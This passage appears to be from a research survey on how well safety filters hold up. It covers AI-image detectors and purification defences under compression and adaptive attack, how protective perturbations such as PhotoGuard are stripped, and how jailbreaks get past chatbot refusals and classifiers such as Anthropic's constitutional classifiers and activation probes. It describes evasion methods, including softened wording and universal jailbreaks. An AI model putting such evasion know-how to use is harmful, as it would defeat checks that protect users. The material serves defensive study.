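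A detector's accuracy on compressed pictures also depends on which generator made them. *DailyBench* (2026) reports that at JPEG quality 50, one detector was 73.8 percent accurate on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 81.7 percent on those from FLUX.2, and close to perfect on those from GPT-Image.

Laboratory compression is more controlled than what happens to a picture that people share. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, sent 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures through apps including WhatsApp, Instagram, Telegram and X, between two and six times each. Of 17 detectors, 14 became worse at recognising the generated pictures. Three of those lost about 72, 80 and 97 percentage points. The detector with the largest drop, SAFE, must have recognised nearly all the generated pictures before sharing and almost none afterwards.

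Sharing hardly affected some detectors. DIRE, which uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the picture, recognised 89.7 percent of the fakes before sharing and 90.3 percent afterwards. But when Li and colleagues printed or displayed the pictures and then scanned or photographed them, DIRE recognised only 1.4 percent of the fakes, while its accuracy on real pictures rose to 98.9 percent, because it labelled almost everything real. Robustness to one kind of loss evidently doesn't carry over to another.

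Li and colleagues tested 192 people and found that they also became less accurate at telling whether pictures were generated after the pictures had been shared and re-photographed, though they improved after studying a few examples. Telling whether a picture is generated is harder than telling what it shows, so a viewer who can no longer spot the signs of a generator can still see a flood or a riot.

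### When compression seems to help

File formats mostly explain one of the published results suggesting that compression improves detectors, according to Zhou and Wang (2026) in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* Their test set had 800 real pictures from JPEG files and 700 generated ones from PNG files, which are lossless. With one version of a reconstruction-based detector, AUROC rose from 0.740 on the original files to 0.762 at JPEG quality 50.

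The coefficients above show how this can happen. A value that JPEG has already rounded to 112 stays at 112 if someone saves the picture again with the same step. JPEG compression therefore tends to change the real pictures less than the generated ones, which have not been saved as JPEGs before, and a detector can detect that difference.

Zhou and Wang then saved every picture at quality 95 before starting the test, so that all of them had last been compressed the same way. The rise shrank from 0.022 to 0.011, and nearly all of the rest came from BigGAN, an older generator with low-resolution output. A version of the detector with a different similarity measure showed the expected decline, from 0.835 to 0.775. Some benchmarks still mix formats. For example, *TextRich* stores its generated pictures as PNG files and some of its real ones as JPEG.

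How a detector prepares a picture can matter more than compression. That same version reached an AUROC of 0.911 when Zhou and Wang resized the BigGAN pictures before the check, but only 0.528, close to guessing, when they kept the original resolution.

### What this means for unsafe-image filters

None of these detectors checks whether a picture breaks a content policy. For filters that do, such as classifiers of sexual images, figures from before and after lossy processing are hard to find. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested how well models separate unsafe pictures from safe ones, but it used deliberate perturbations rather than compression.

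Lossy processing probably affects unsafe-image filters less. A nudity filter has to recognise bodies, which are still plainly visible after JPEG compression removes the skin's fine texture. Many filters, including Stable Diffusion's, use CLIP's general description of the picture. Li and colleagues found that one detector, AIDE, still worked well even on scanned and photographed copies. They think this is probably because it uses CLIP, whose information about a picture's content survives such processing.

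This is an inference, though, and some evidence points against it. UnivFD also uses CLIP's features, and it lost about 10 points in the compression table. General vision-language models did well on Li and colleagues' original files, where GPT-4o beat 16 of the specialised detectors, but they did substantially worse after the files were shared. All of these models were judging whether a picture was generated, so their losses may be a poor guide to nudity detection. Either way, lossy processing could change the verdict on pictures that score close to a filter's threshold.

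### Who handles the picture last?

Whether lossy processing helps someone evade a filter depends on where the filter is applied. ChatGPT's output filter checks a generated picture before users can compress, blur or print it, or add a perturbation to its pixels. Users can influence the output only through their requests and uploads, so this filter mostly has to withstand clever requests.

A social platform's filter is in a weaker position because the user makes the last change to a picture before the platform receives it. Several other apps may already have compressed the picture, and the loss may be innocent or meant to remove traces. An input filter on an image editor has the same problem, because the photograph comes from the user's own device.

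Before classifying an upload, the platform can compress, resize or rebuild it in the hope of destroying any perturbation added to evade the filter. It can do this to a private copy and still show the audience the original. Damage to the picture then matters only if it leads to a wrong classification.

### Cleaning a picture before classifying it

Cleaning an image before classifying it is an attractive defence because the operator can add it to an existing classifier without retraining. The cleaning step can be an ordinary transformation such as JPEG compression, or purification with a generative model. Purification methods from 2018 used types of generator that predate modern diffusion models.

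Such a scheme should be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knows the JPEG step sizes can look for changes that survive the rounding, like the one that took 118 to 121. These changes are hard to find with standard attacks, which calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would move the score. A tiny change usually leaves a rounded coefficient unchanged, so the calculation returns zero and the defence looks stronger than it is. Randomness in the cleaning step causes a similar problem, because the result changes on every run. By 2018, Athalye and colleagues had proposed general remedies for both problems. The attacker replaces a step like rounding with a smooth approximation, and averages over many runs when the defence is random.

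*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations. DiffPure adds a moderate amount of random noise to the incoming picture, has the diffusion model remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. There must be enough noise to disrupt the perturbation, but not so much that it destroys the content the classifier needs. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and perturbed pictures grow closer together as the noise increases.

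Against a standard set of attacks, DiffPure beat the best classifiers trained on adversarial examples by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 on ImageNet. The attacks were adaptive, but they relied on a numerical shortcut because tracing each pixel's effect through the entire denoising process takes too much memory.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that such shortcuts had weakened the attacks. They traced the effects through the full denoising process where they could, and through a shorter version where they couldn't. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 levels.

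| Defence | Under the earlier kind of attack | Under Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

A fifth defence, SODEF, did worse under the better attack (49.3 percent) than its underlying classifier did with no such defence (53.7 percent).

Chen and colleagues cut DiffPure's robustness to 44.5 percent, and another re-evaluation got 45.8 percent, so its lower figure here seems solid. These results are well below the first claims but also well above zero, which raises the question of why any robustness remains.

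### Why some robustness remains

Liu and Wei found that purification moves a perturbed picture further from the clean original, rather than closer as one might expect. In one test on CIFAR-10, the average distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it, and structural similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Nie and colleagues' own theory allows for this, since their upper limit on the distance rises with the amount of noise.

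Liu and Wei attribute the robustness partly to randomness. When they purified the same picture repeatedly, the results varied widely, and the noise inside the diffusion model affected the output about 170 times as much as small differences between input pictures did. A perturbation that an attacker optimizes for one run will therefore be poorly suited to the next.

Diffusion purification also makes similar versions of a picture more alike, a kind of compression that doesn't save disk space. Liu and Wei fixed the random noise and purified many slightly different versions of one picture. Purification shrank the cluster of versions from a radius of about 1.0 to 0.24. This removed most of the differences that might have fooled the classifier, much as rounding can turn both 113 and 116 into 112. Diffusion models that shrank the cluster more gave more robustness with the noise fixed. Liu and Wei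 regard only this robustness as genuine.

The test that put DiffPure at 16.8 percent controlled the randomness, and researchers disagree about how such evaluations should treat it. An operator can draw fresh random numbers for each upload and keep them secret, so 16.8 percent is probably too low for a deployed filter facing a single attempt. But an attacker who can upload the same picture repeatedly gets a new draw each time and needs only one favorable draw.

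Purification also degrades pictures that nobody has attacked. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, measured how much purifiers alter ordinary ImageNet pictures. DiffPure's output had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 25.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 levels per colour value. In their examples, the textures of a kiwi, some bread and a strawberry changed noticeably. Their own purifier, which doesn't use diffusion, reached 34.8 decibels, or about 5 levels.

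Chen and Lu argue that diffusion models pull unfamiliar pictures towards the pictures they were trained on. A classifier trained on pictures with odd colour casts may handle such a picture well but fail on the purified version. For a content filter, that could mean more false positives. Chen and Lu compared robustness using attacks designed without knowledge of the purifier, so it is still unknown how well the gentler purifier would resist a determined attacker.

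### Removing protection from pictures

Lossy processing also works against defenders, because it can remove protective perturbations such as those PhotoGuard adds to a picture. Glaze, a similar tool, is meant to stop generators from imitating an artist's style. Once the owner publishes a protected picture, anyone can download a copy and process it.

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such protections, including PhotoGuard, on 2,100 editing tasks. Each task combined one of 42 pictures with an instruction and a region to change. Every perturbation targeted Stable Diffusion 1.5 and could alter a colour value by up to 16 levels. The editor worked on the protected picture, a JPEG copy, or a copy rebuilt by a different kind of generator. The table gives FID scores comparing these edits with edits of the clean originals. A lower score means less protection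 remains.

| Protection | Edited as published | After JPEG | After rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 60.4 | 49.8 | 24.5 |
| AdvPaint | 78.8 | 37.6 | 21.1 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53.5 | 28.7 | 19.9 |
| Mist | 71.8 | 47.2 | 29.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 69.9 | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| SDS | 42.6 | 38.9 | 22.2 |
| None | reference | 14.4 | 19.3 |

Rebuilding an unprotected picture gives a score of 19.3 (bottom row). DiffusionGuard's score is 19.9, so almost none of its protection survived. PhotoGuard and Mist kept a little more of theirs. JPEG was less effective at this strength and barely weakened the protection from SDS.

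When Zhao and colleagues halved the permitted change to 8 levels, JPEG worked better, bringing DiffusionGuard's figure down from 35.5 to 18.8, slightly below what the rebuilding achieved. JPEG's rounding is more likely to erase smaller changes. An owner could use a stronger perturbation, but perturbations at the 16-level limit already distorted the pictures significantly, and Zhao and colleagues consider that about as strong as anyone could realistically use.

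The ability to imitate an artist's style was even easier to restore. Zhao and colleagues trained a generator on works by three artists and used CLIP to identify the style of its output. CLIP identified the style correctly in 99.7 percent of the imitations when the works were unprotected, and in 12.3 percent when PhotoGuard protected them with the 8-level limit. JPEG compression alone brought that figure back to 92.3 percent. When AdvDM protected the works, JPEG brought it back to only 66 percent, but rebuilding the pictures brought it back to 99.7 percent.

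The study didn't test Glaze. According to Zhao and colleagues, Hönig and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that simple processing, such as adding noise or enlarging the picture, can weaken both Glaze and Mist.

Rebuilding a picture works so well because a perturbation exploits quirks of the model it was computed for, and other models don't share all of them. A perturbation computed for one classifier may fail on another. A generator that rebuilds the picture also produces a new copy without most of the perturbation, and that copy stays clean for every later edit. Some editors do this unintentionally. ChatGPT, Gemini and three other services edited the protected pictures about as well as clean ones, with no cleaning beforehand.

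### The same purifier in front of a classifier

Zhao and colleagues also put their best purifier in front of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and tested it on 1,024 ImageNet pictures. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 4 levels.

| Cleaning step | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| DiffPure | 64.4% | 63.2% |
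| Zhao and colleagues' purifier | 69.0% | 65.6% |

The jump from 0 to 65.6 percent is less reassuring than it looks because the attack did not account for the purifier. Zhao and colleagues computed the perturbations against the bare classifier and only then cleaned the pictures, so the test, as they acknowledge, is non-adaptive. It shows that purification removes most of the harm from a perturbation designed for an undefended classifier, but not how the combination would do against someone who planned for the purifier. Lee and Kim's results strongly suggest that the figure would fall. DiffPure also scores well in this test, but better attacks cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 27 points.

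The purifier also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 9.5 points. ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them easily confused, so a filter that makes a yes-or-no decision might lose less accuracy. An operator would still have to check the purifier's effect on harmless uploads before turning it on.

A photographer who perturbs her pictures is in the same position as the attacker in that test. She has to choose a perturbation before she knows what anyone will do to the picture, and she can't recall the copies when a better purifier comes out. Someone trying to evade a platform's filter can change a failed upload and try again, and can account for the cleaning step after learning of it. Lossy processing is therefore a more serious obstacle for the photographer, largely because she has to choose the perturbation first. She would still be at a disadvantage if generators were as easy to fool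 as classifiers.

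## In language systems, do the model's refusals or the filters hold better?

Whether a chatbot's filters hold better than its refusals depends on the filter. Filters that Anthropic trained for one subject, weapons of mass destruction, stopped far more jailbreaks than its model's refusals did. In a direct comparison, general-purpose filters set to block few harmless requests did about as well as a model's refusals, and the two often missed the same requests.

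### Published jailbreaks and ready-made filters

Xin and colleagues tested leading jailbreak techniques against models with filters, and nearly all the techniques triggered at least one filter. Success rates against a model with no filter therefore probably overstate how well an attacker would do against a commercial service.

"At least one filter" is a weak standard, though, because an attacker only has to beat the filter in use. Suppose six filters each catch a different one of six techniques and miss the other five. Every technique triggers at least one filter, but a service that relies on any single filter is open to five of the six. In Xin and colleagues' tests, most attempts using one technique got past OpenAI's moderation service. Another company's filter might have caught them, but that wouldn't protect customers who rely on OpenAI's.

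A service that ran all the filters at once would block every harmless request that any of them flagged. PromptGuard flagged every prompt in Xin and colleagues' comparison, so a group that included it would catch every technique by blocking everything. Without PromptGuard, the group would still block at least 14 percent of the harmless prompts, because o3 alone blocked that many. Those prompts were deliberately close to forbidden topics, so the share of ordinary traffic blocked would be much lower.

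False-positive rates also vary with the filter's version and the choice of harmless prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which proposes its own jailbreak defence, reports a false-positive rate of 0.6 percent for PromptGuard on a different set of harmless prompts, and 2.2 percent for OpenAI's moderation service, where Xin and colleagues' figures imply about 5 percent. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and found that they differed widely in the balance between missed harm and needless blocking. The ShieldGemma filters and LlamaGuard-2 blocked harmless material much more often than they missed harmful material. The filters also had more trouble with requests in ciphers and other encodings.

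### The same requests for the model and the filter

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested a model and four filters on the same 647 harmful requests from three public collections. Karne prepared each request in three wordings, which put the same aim indirectly, directly or bluntly. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, responded to each wording eight times. The four open filters, from Meta, Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI and OpenAI, scored only the requests. Karne set each filter's threshold to flag 1 percent of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

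The table gives the share of the 647 requests that each one stopped. The model's column counts a request as stopped only if the model never complied with it in eight tries.

| Wording | Model's refusals | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 47% | 15% | 40% | 54% | 59% |
| Direct | 89% | 77% | 89% | 88% | 74% |
| Blunt | 98% | 94% | 99% | 99% | 76% |

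Neither the model's refusals nor the filters were clearly better. On indirect requests, two filters did better than the model and two did worse. On direct requests, three filters nearly matched or slightly outperformed the model, while gpt-oss-safeguard did much worse. The comparison slightly disadvantages the model because it had eight chances to fail.

Indirect wording can lead a model to give harmful answers to requests it would otherwise refuse. Karne examined 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. To test whether the softer versions were simply milder requests that the model was right to answer, Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original requests. For 297 of the 344, both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

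The wording changed in this test, but nobody was trying to beat a particular filter. Anthropic's tests, by contrast, used people who watched the verdicts and adapted.

### Filters trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues described Anthropic's first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The name comes from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that the filters learn to apply. The training works like this:

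1. Staff write lists of permitted and restricted subjects. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while help with acquiring restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model with no refusal training writes requests on subjects from both lists, along with answers.
3. An automated process translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also generates new attacks.
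4. The team trains language models to classify the examples, and adds harmless requests and answers from other sources to keep false positives down.

When a new threat appears, the team can change the rules and generate new training data, without waiting to collect real attacks.

The output filter gives a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. Each score estimates whether the complete answer will turn out harmful. Since one score above the threshold stops the answer for good, the number that matters is the highest score so far:

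$$p_T=\max_{\tau\le T}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here $z_\tau$ is the raw score at token $\tau$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Training on this maximum alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects the result. Sharma and colleagues therefore first trained on the score at every token and gradually shifted towards the maximum.

Anthropic's best-known figures for 2025 come from two systems, the earlier of which was a strict prototype. Through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. About 183 people actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they reported "over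 3,000" hours. None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. One report looked like a complete success until the team traced it to a bug. The output filter had flagged the answers correctly, but the software kept sending the user up to 128 more tokens.

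Anthropic tested the later system, which was trained to block help with chemical weapons, on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. With only the model's refusals, 86 percent of the prompts succeeded, and adding the filters reduced that to 4.4 percent. The system was also practical to run. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. They increased the computation required by 23.7 percent.

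In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system of this kind for a week. The 339 people who got past at least one of eight questions together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that worked on every question. Sharma and colleagues' automated attacks had included no such technique, so the automated test underestimated what people could find. However, the public had an advantage over real criminals, because a grading program told them whether each answer was detailed enough.

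### How much each layer stopped

The 86 percent figure makes refusals look very weak, partly because of how Anthropic chose the prompts. It included many of the most effective attacks on current models and removed any prompts that failed against a model without refusal training. Sharma and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, using a random tenth of the prompts from the rewards programme.

| Defence | Attempts that succeeded |
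|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

Most of the attempts failed even with no defence, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards that the answers were no longer harmful. Of the attempts that could succeed, refusal training stopped about one in eight, and the two filters stopped about 96 percent of the rest.

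This is strong evidence for the filters, but a few biases favor them. The prototype filters blocked 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so they would have stopped many attacks through overblocking alone. Sharma and colleagues report that a newer version did even better on these prompts while wrongly refusing only about 1.74 percent of traffic, but nobody had designed the attacks to beat that version. Many participants also used established jailbreaks, which people had developed against models without filters, so the refusals faced techniques that had already beaten them.

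The 2025 comparison used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and may well understate how well a current model's refusals hold. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that refusals have since improved, although its figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because OpenAI used different attacks.

### Scoring the answer with its conversation

Attackers could sometimes get past the 2025 system, which filtered requests and answers separately, by disguising or dividing forbidden content so that neither the request nor the answer looked harmful alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate filters with a single "exchange classifier", which makes this harder because it scores the request and the answer together.

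The exchange classifier cost about 50 percent more to run than the pair of filters, which is why Cunningham and colleagues added the cheaper first stage. That stage cost about a third as much as the strong classifier behind it. If checking one exchange with the strong classifier costs 1 unit, and a tenth of the traffic reaches it, the average cost of the two stages is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{10}\times 1\approx 0.43.$$

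The lighter classifier, which runs on everything, accounts for about 77 percent of that, so any large further saving had to come from it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe.

### Activation probes

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model uses these to compute its next word. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of them, like the linear filter described earlier.

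A probe adds very little computation because the generator has already done nearly all of it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate language model used as the filter would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual training, one of which was to average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens so that one strange word can't stop an answer. For example, a score of 16 on one token and 0 on the other 15 averages to 1.

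The other change deals with answers that begin innocently. A harmful answer and a harmless one may share the same opening paragraph, and the training labels cover only whole exchanges. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 percent throughout that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{k}e^{\bar z_k}}$$

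Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, and $w_t$ is the weight of that token's error in training. Errors on tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange counts heavily because it would cut off a legitimate answer.

The best probe let through roughly 1.4 percent of about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. It nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because two classifiers' scores had more in common than a probe's and a classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights of each combination on the same exchanges they used to test it, so the reported results for the combinations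 are slightly too favorable.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, claims that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can control what Claude writes more easily than its internal activations. But in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put a probe on the middle layers of Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and it blocked none of the prompts that an attack had adapted to it, although it separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts well (AUROC 0.93).

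Karne's two probes also did poorly, catching 21 and 22 percent of the indirect requests that the model answered. They scored only the request, while Anthropic's probe also scores the answer as the model writes it. This extra information may matter more than any inherent robustness of activations.

### What the 2026 figures are measured against

In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For that traffic, the verdict depends on both scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. The table compares this system with its predecessors. A serious break is a technique that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

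| System | Serious breaks | Attempts | Relative cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In their abstract, Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive system in the table. Compared with the pair of input and output filters, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1 percent of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the 2025 paper's figure for its filters was 23.7 percent.

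The refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that the filters score traffic without blocking it. Anthropic calls this an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, but that figure was an increase in the refusal rate, measured on a small sample. The pair of input and output filters in the table refused 0.073 percent, so the drop from that rate is about a third. The two systems in between refused less than the final one.

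Attackers made 198,000 attempts to break the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious break, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the rate for the input and output filters, they would have found three or four serious breaks and about one universal jailbreak. These numbers are too small to show that the final system is harder to break than its immediate predecessors. The three newer systems together give stronger evidence of improvement over the input and output filters, with 8 serious breaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the earlier rate. However, the systems guarded different Claude models, and the questions and payments also changed.

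The counts also omit expert testers outside the rewards programme, who used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe.

### When both layers miss the same request

OpenAI and Anthropic both defend the use of several layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that if one layer fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail on different requests. With a model and one filter, a forbidden answer reaches the user with probability

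$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{model complies})\times P(\text{filter misses}\mid\text{model complies}).$$

Suppose the model complies with 20 percent of attempts and the filter misses 5 percent of those. Then 1 percent of attempts succeed. If the model and the filter tend to fail on the same inputs, the filter might instead miss 40 percent of the attempts the model complies with, and 8 percent of all attempts would succeed.

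An ordinary test of the filter could hide this. Suppose the model complies with 20 of 100 attempts and refuses 80, and the filter misses 8 of the 20 and 4 of the 80. The filter's overall miss rate is 12 percent. Multiplying that by the model's 20 percent compliance rate would predict a success rate of 2.4 percent, but the true rate is 8 percent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed write the same relationship with a correlation, $\rho$, between the failures of two layers that fail with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$:

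$$P(\text{both fail})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When the layers fail independently, $\rho$ is zero and only the product remains. In the invented example, $\rho$ is about 0.43. A second layer with correlated failures still helps if it blocks some of what gets past the first, but it helps less than the separate test results suggest.

Karne measured the overlap between the filters and the model's refusals by splitting the requests into those the model answered and those it refused. When the requests were worded indirectly, every filter caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones.

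| Filter | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

The model answered about 53 percent of the indirect requests at least once in eight tries. It would still have answered about half of all the requests with Llama Guard 3 in front of it, and about a quarter with gpt-oss-safeguard.

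Karne traces the overlap to blunt wording, which both the model and the filters treat as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne kept the text of the indirect requests the same but shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction that separates blunt from indirect wording. The share of requests it flagged rose from 26 to 100 percent. A direction computed from harmless requests alone worked nearly as well, which suggests that the filter was responding to tone as much as to danger.

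Adding more filters of the same kind didn't help much. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, the best pair of filters cut the number missed from 153 to 108. But the pair also raised the false-positive rate to 1.8 percent, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed only 116. Training worked better. After Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, it caught 89 percent of the indirect requests that the model answered, up from 24 percent on the same held-out set. It also began to flag about 9 percent of harmless questions that contain violent words, such as how to kill a computer process.

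Some requests may be easier to get answered whatever the defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards and found a correlation of 0.62 between the requests that succeeded each time. None of their pairs of safeguards showed a clearly higher correlation. Two layers can therefore fail together without sharing a design flaw, which makes it hard to find a second layer that fails independently.

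How well a filter works also depends on the attack. In the same study, a general-purpose filter cut one attack's success rate from 74 percent to 3 percent. A different attack got past the same filter 19 percent of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

### How many tries does the attacker get?

Even a 1 percent success rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

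$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 10 attempts give just under a 10 percent chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance. At 8 percent per attempt, 10 attempts give a 57 percent chance. Limiting attempts therefore helps, but it works best when the layers behind it are already good.

Real attempts aren't independent. Repeating the same request helps an attacker less than the formula implies, because the filter's result rarely changes. Learning from each failure helps more than it implies, and once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, the next attempt has far more than a 1 percent chance of succeeding.

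Participants in Anthropic's public test had more than 300,000 chats, an average of almost 900 each. On a real service, Anthropic could have investigated people who repeatedly set off the filters. It could also have changed the filters during the week, as it later did for Claude Fable 5, but it left them unchanged for the test. A limit on attempts works only to the extent that the operator can recognise one person using several accounts.

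An attacker who needs many separate answers is less likely to get them all. Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapons project as a series of steps, each with a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer, a rate based on their most successful participant. The chance of getting detailed answers to all the steps in a ten-step project would be about 0.6 percent. They offer this as an illustration, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. In their test, the hardest question was answered in only 4 reports and the easiest in more than 30.

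### Narrow subjects and in-house tests

Anthropic's filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few ordinary users ask about anything close to those subjects. A filter can therefore be strict about them and still have a low false-positive rate overall. The false positives fall mostly on chemists and biologists. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, a difference that can't be seen in an average over all traffic.

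A general filter has to cover violence, sex and hatred, which come up constantly in news, fiction and everyday talk, and it can wrongly flag only a small share of prompts across all of these topics. Karne allowed each filter to flag 1 percent of the WildChat prompts, ten times the 0.1 percent that Cunningham and colleagues allowed, and the filters still missed at least 45 percent of the indirect requests that the model answered. Even when allowed to flag 10 percent, they missed more than a third of the 344 requests that the model answered only after the wording was softened. Anthropic's results are therefore a poor guide to how a general filter would do under the same pressure.

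The most favourable results also come from the company that built the filters. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that developers still do much of the safety testing internally. It also describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. That criticism applies to Karne's test, which used single requests in English.

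*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an outside comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while breaking those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. This supports the view that a well-defended system can withstand outside attackers, but it doesn't show whether refusals or filters hold better, because the estimates cover each model's safeguards as a whole.

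## Can a filter understand everything its generator can produce?

A filter runs on every request, including the harmless ones, so it has to be fast and use little compute. It is therefore usually much smaller than the generator it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for the gap. A company with a filter that was as capable as its generator and more trustworthy could answer requests with the filter's model and drop the generator. The company would also need a way to ensure that the filter worked as intended.

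The gap is often harmless, because judging an answer tends to be easier than writing it. Someone who couldn't design a nerve agent can usually recognize instructions for making one. The gap matters when the generator can work out a meaning that the filter can't. Two theoretical papers examine whether better engineering could ever prevent this.

### Why filtering by meaning can't be complete

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about form, such as a ban on a list of slurs, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for tax fraud. A program can check rules like the slur ban exactly, but the paper gives two arguments that no filter can enforce rules about meaning perfectly.

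One argument concerns the programs that chatbots write, since an operator may want to block those that would act as malware. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who proved that no method can determine for every program whether it ever finishes. If a filter could always determine whether a program will ever delete the user's files, it could be used to do this. Someone could add a file-deleting step to the end of any program that deletes nothing, and the filter's verdict would show whether the original program ever finishes.

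Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but they cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious filter that blocks every program whose behaviour it can't establish, though such a filter would produce a great many false positives.

The other argument concerns codes and ciphers. An encoded message means the same as the original to anyone who can decode it. Glukhov and colleagues therefore require that a filter which forbids a text must also forbid every encoded version of it, if the recipient can reverse the code. They assume that the model can apply any code the user describes. The proof then runs as follows:

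1. Suppose the filter permits some answers and forbids others.
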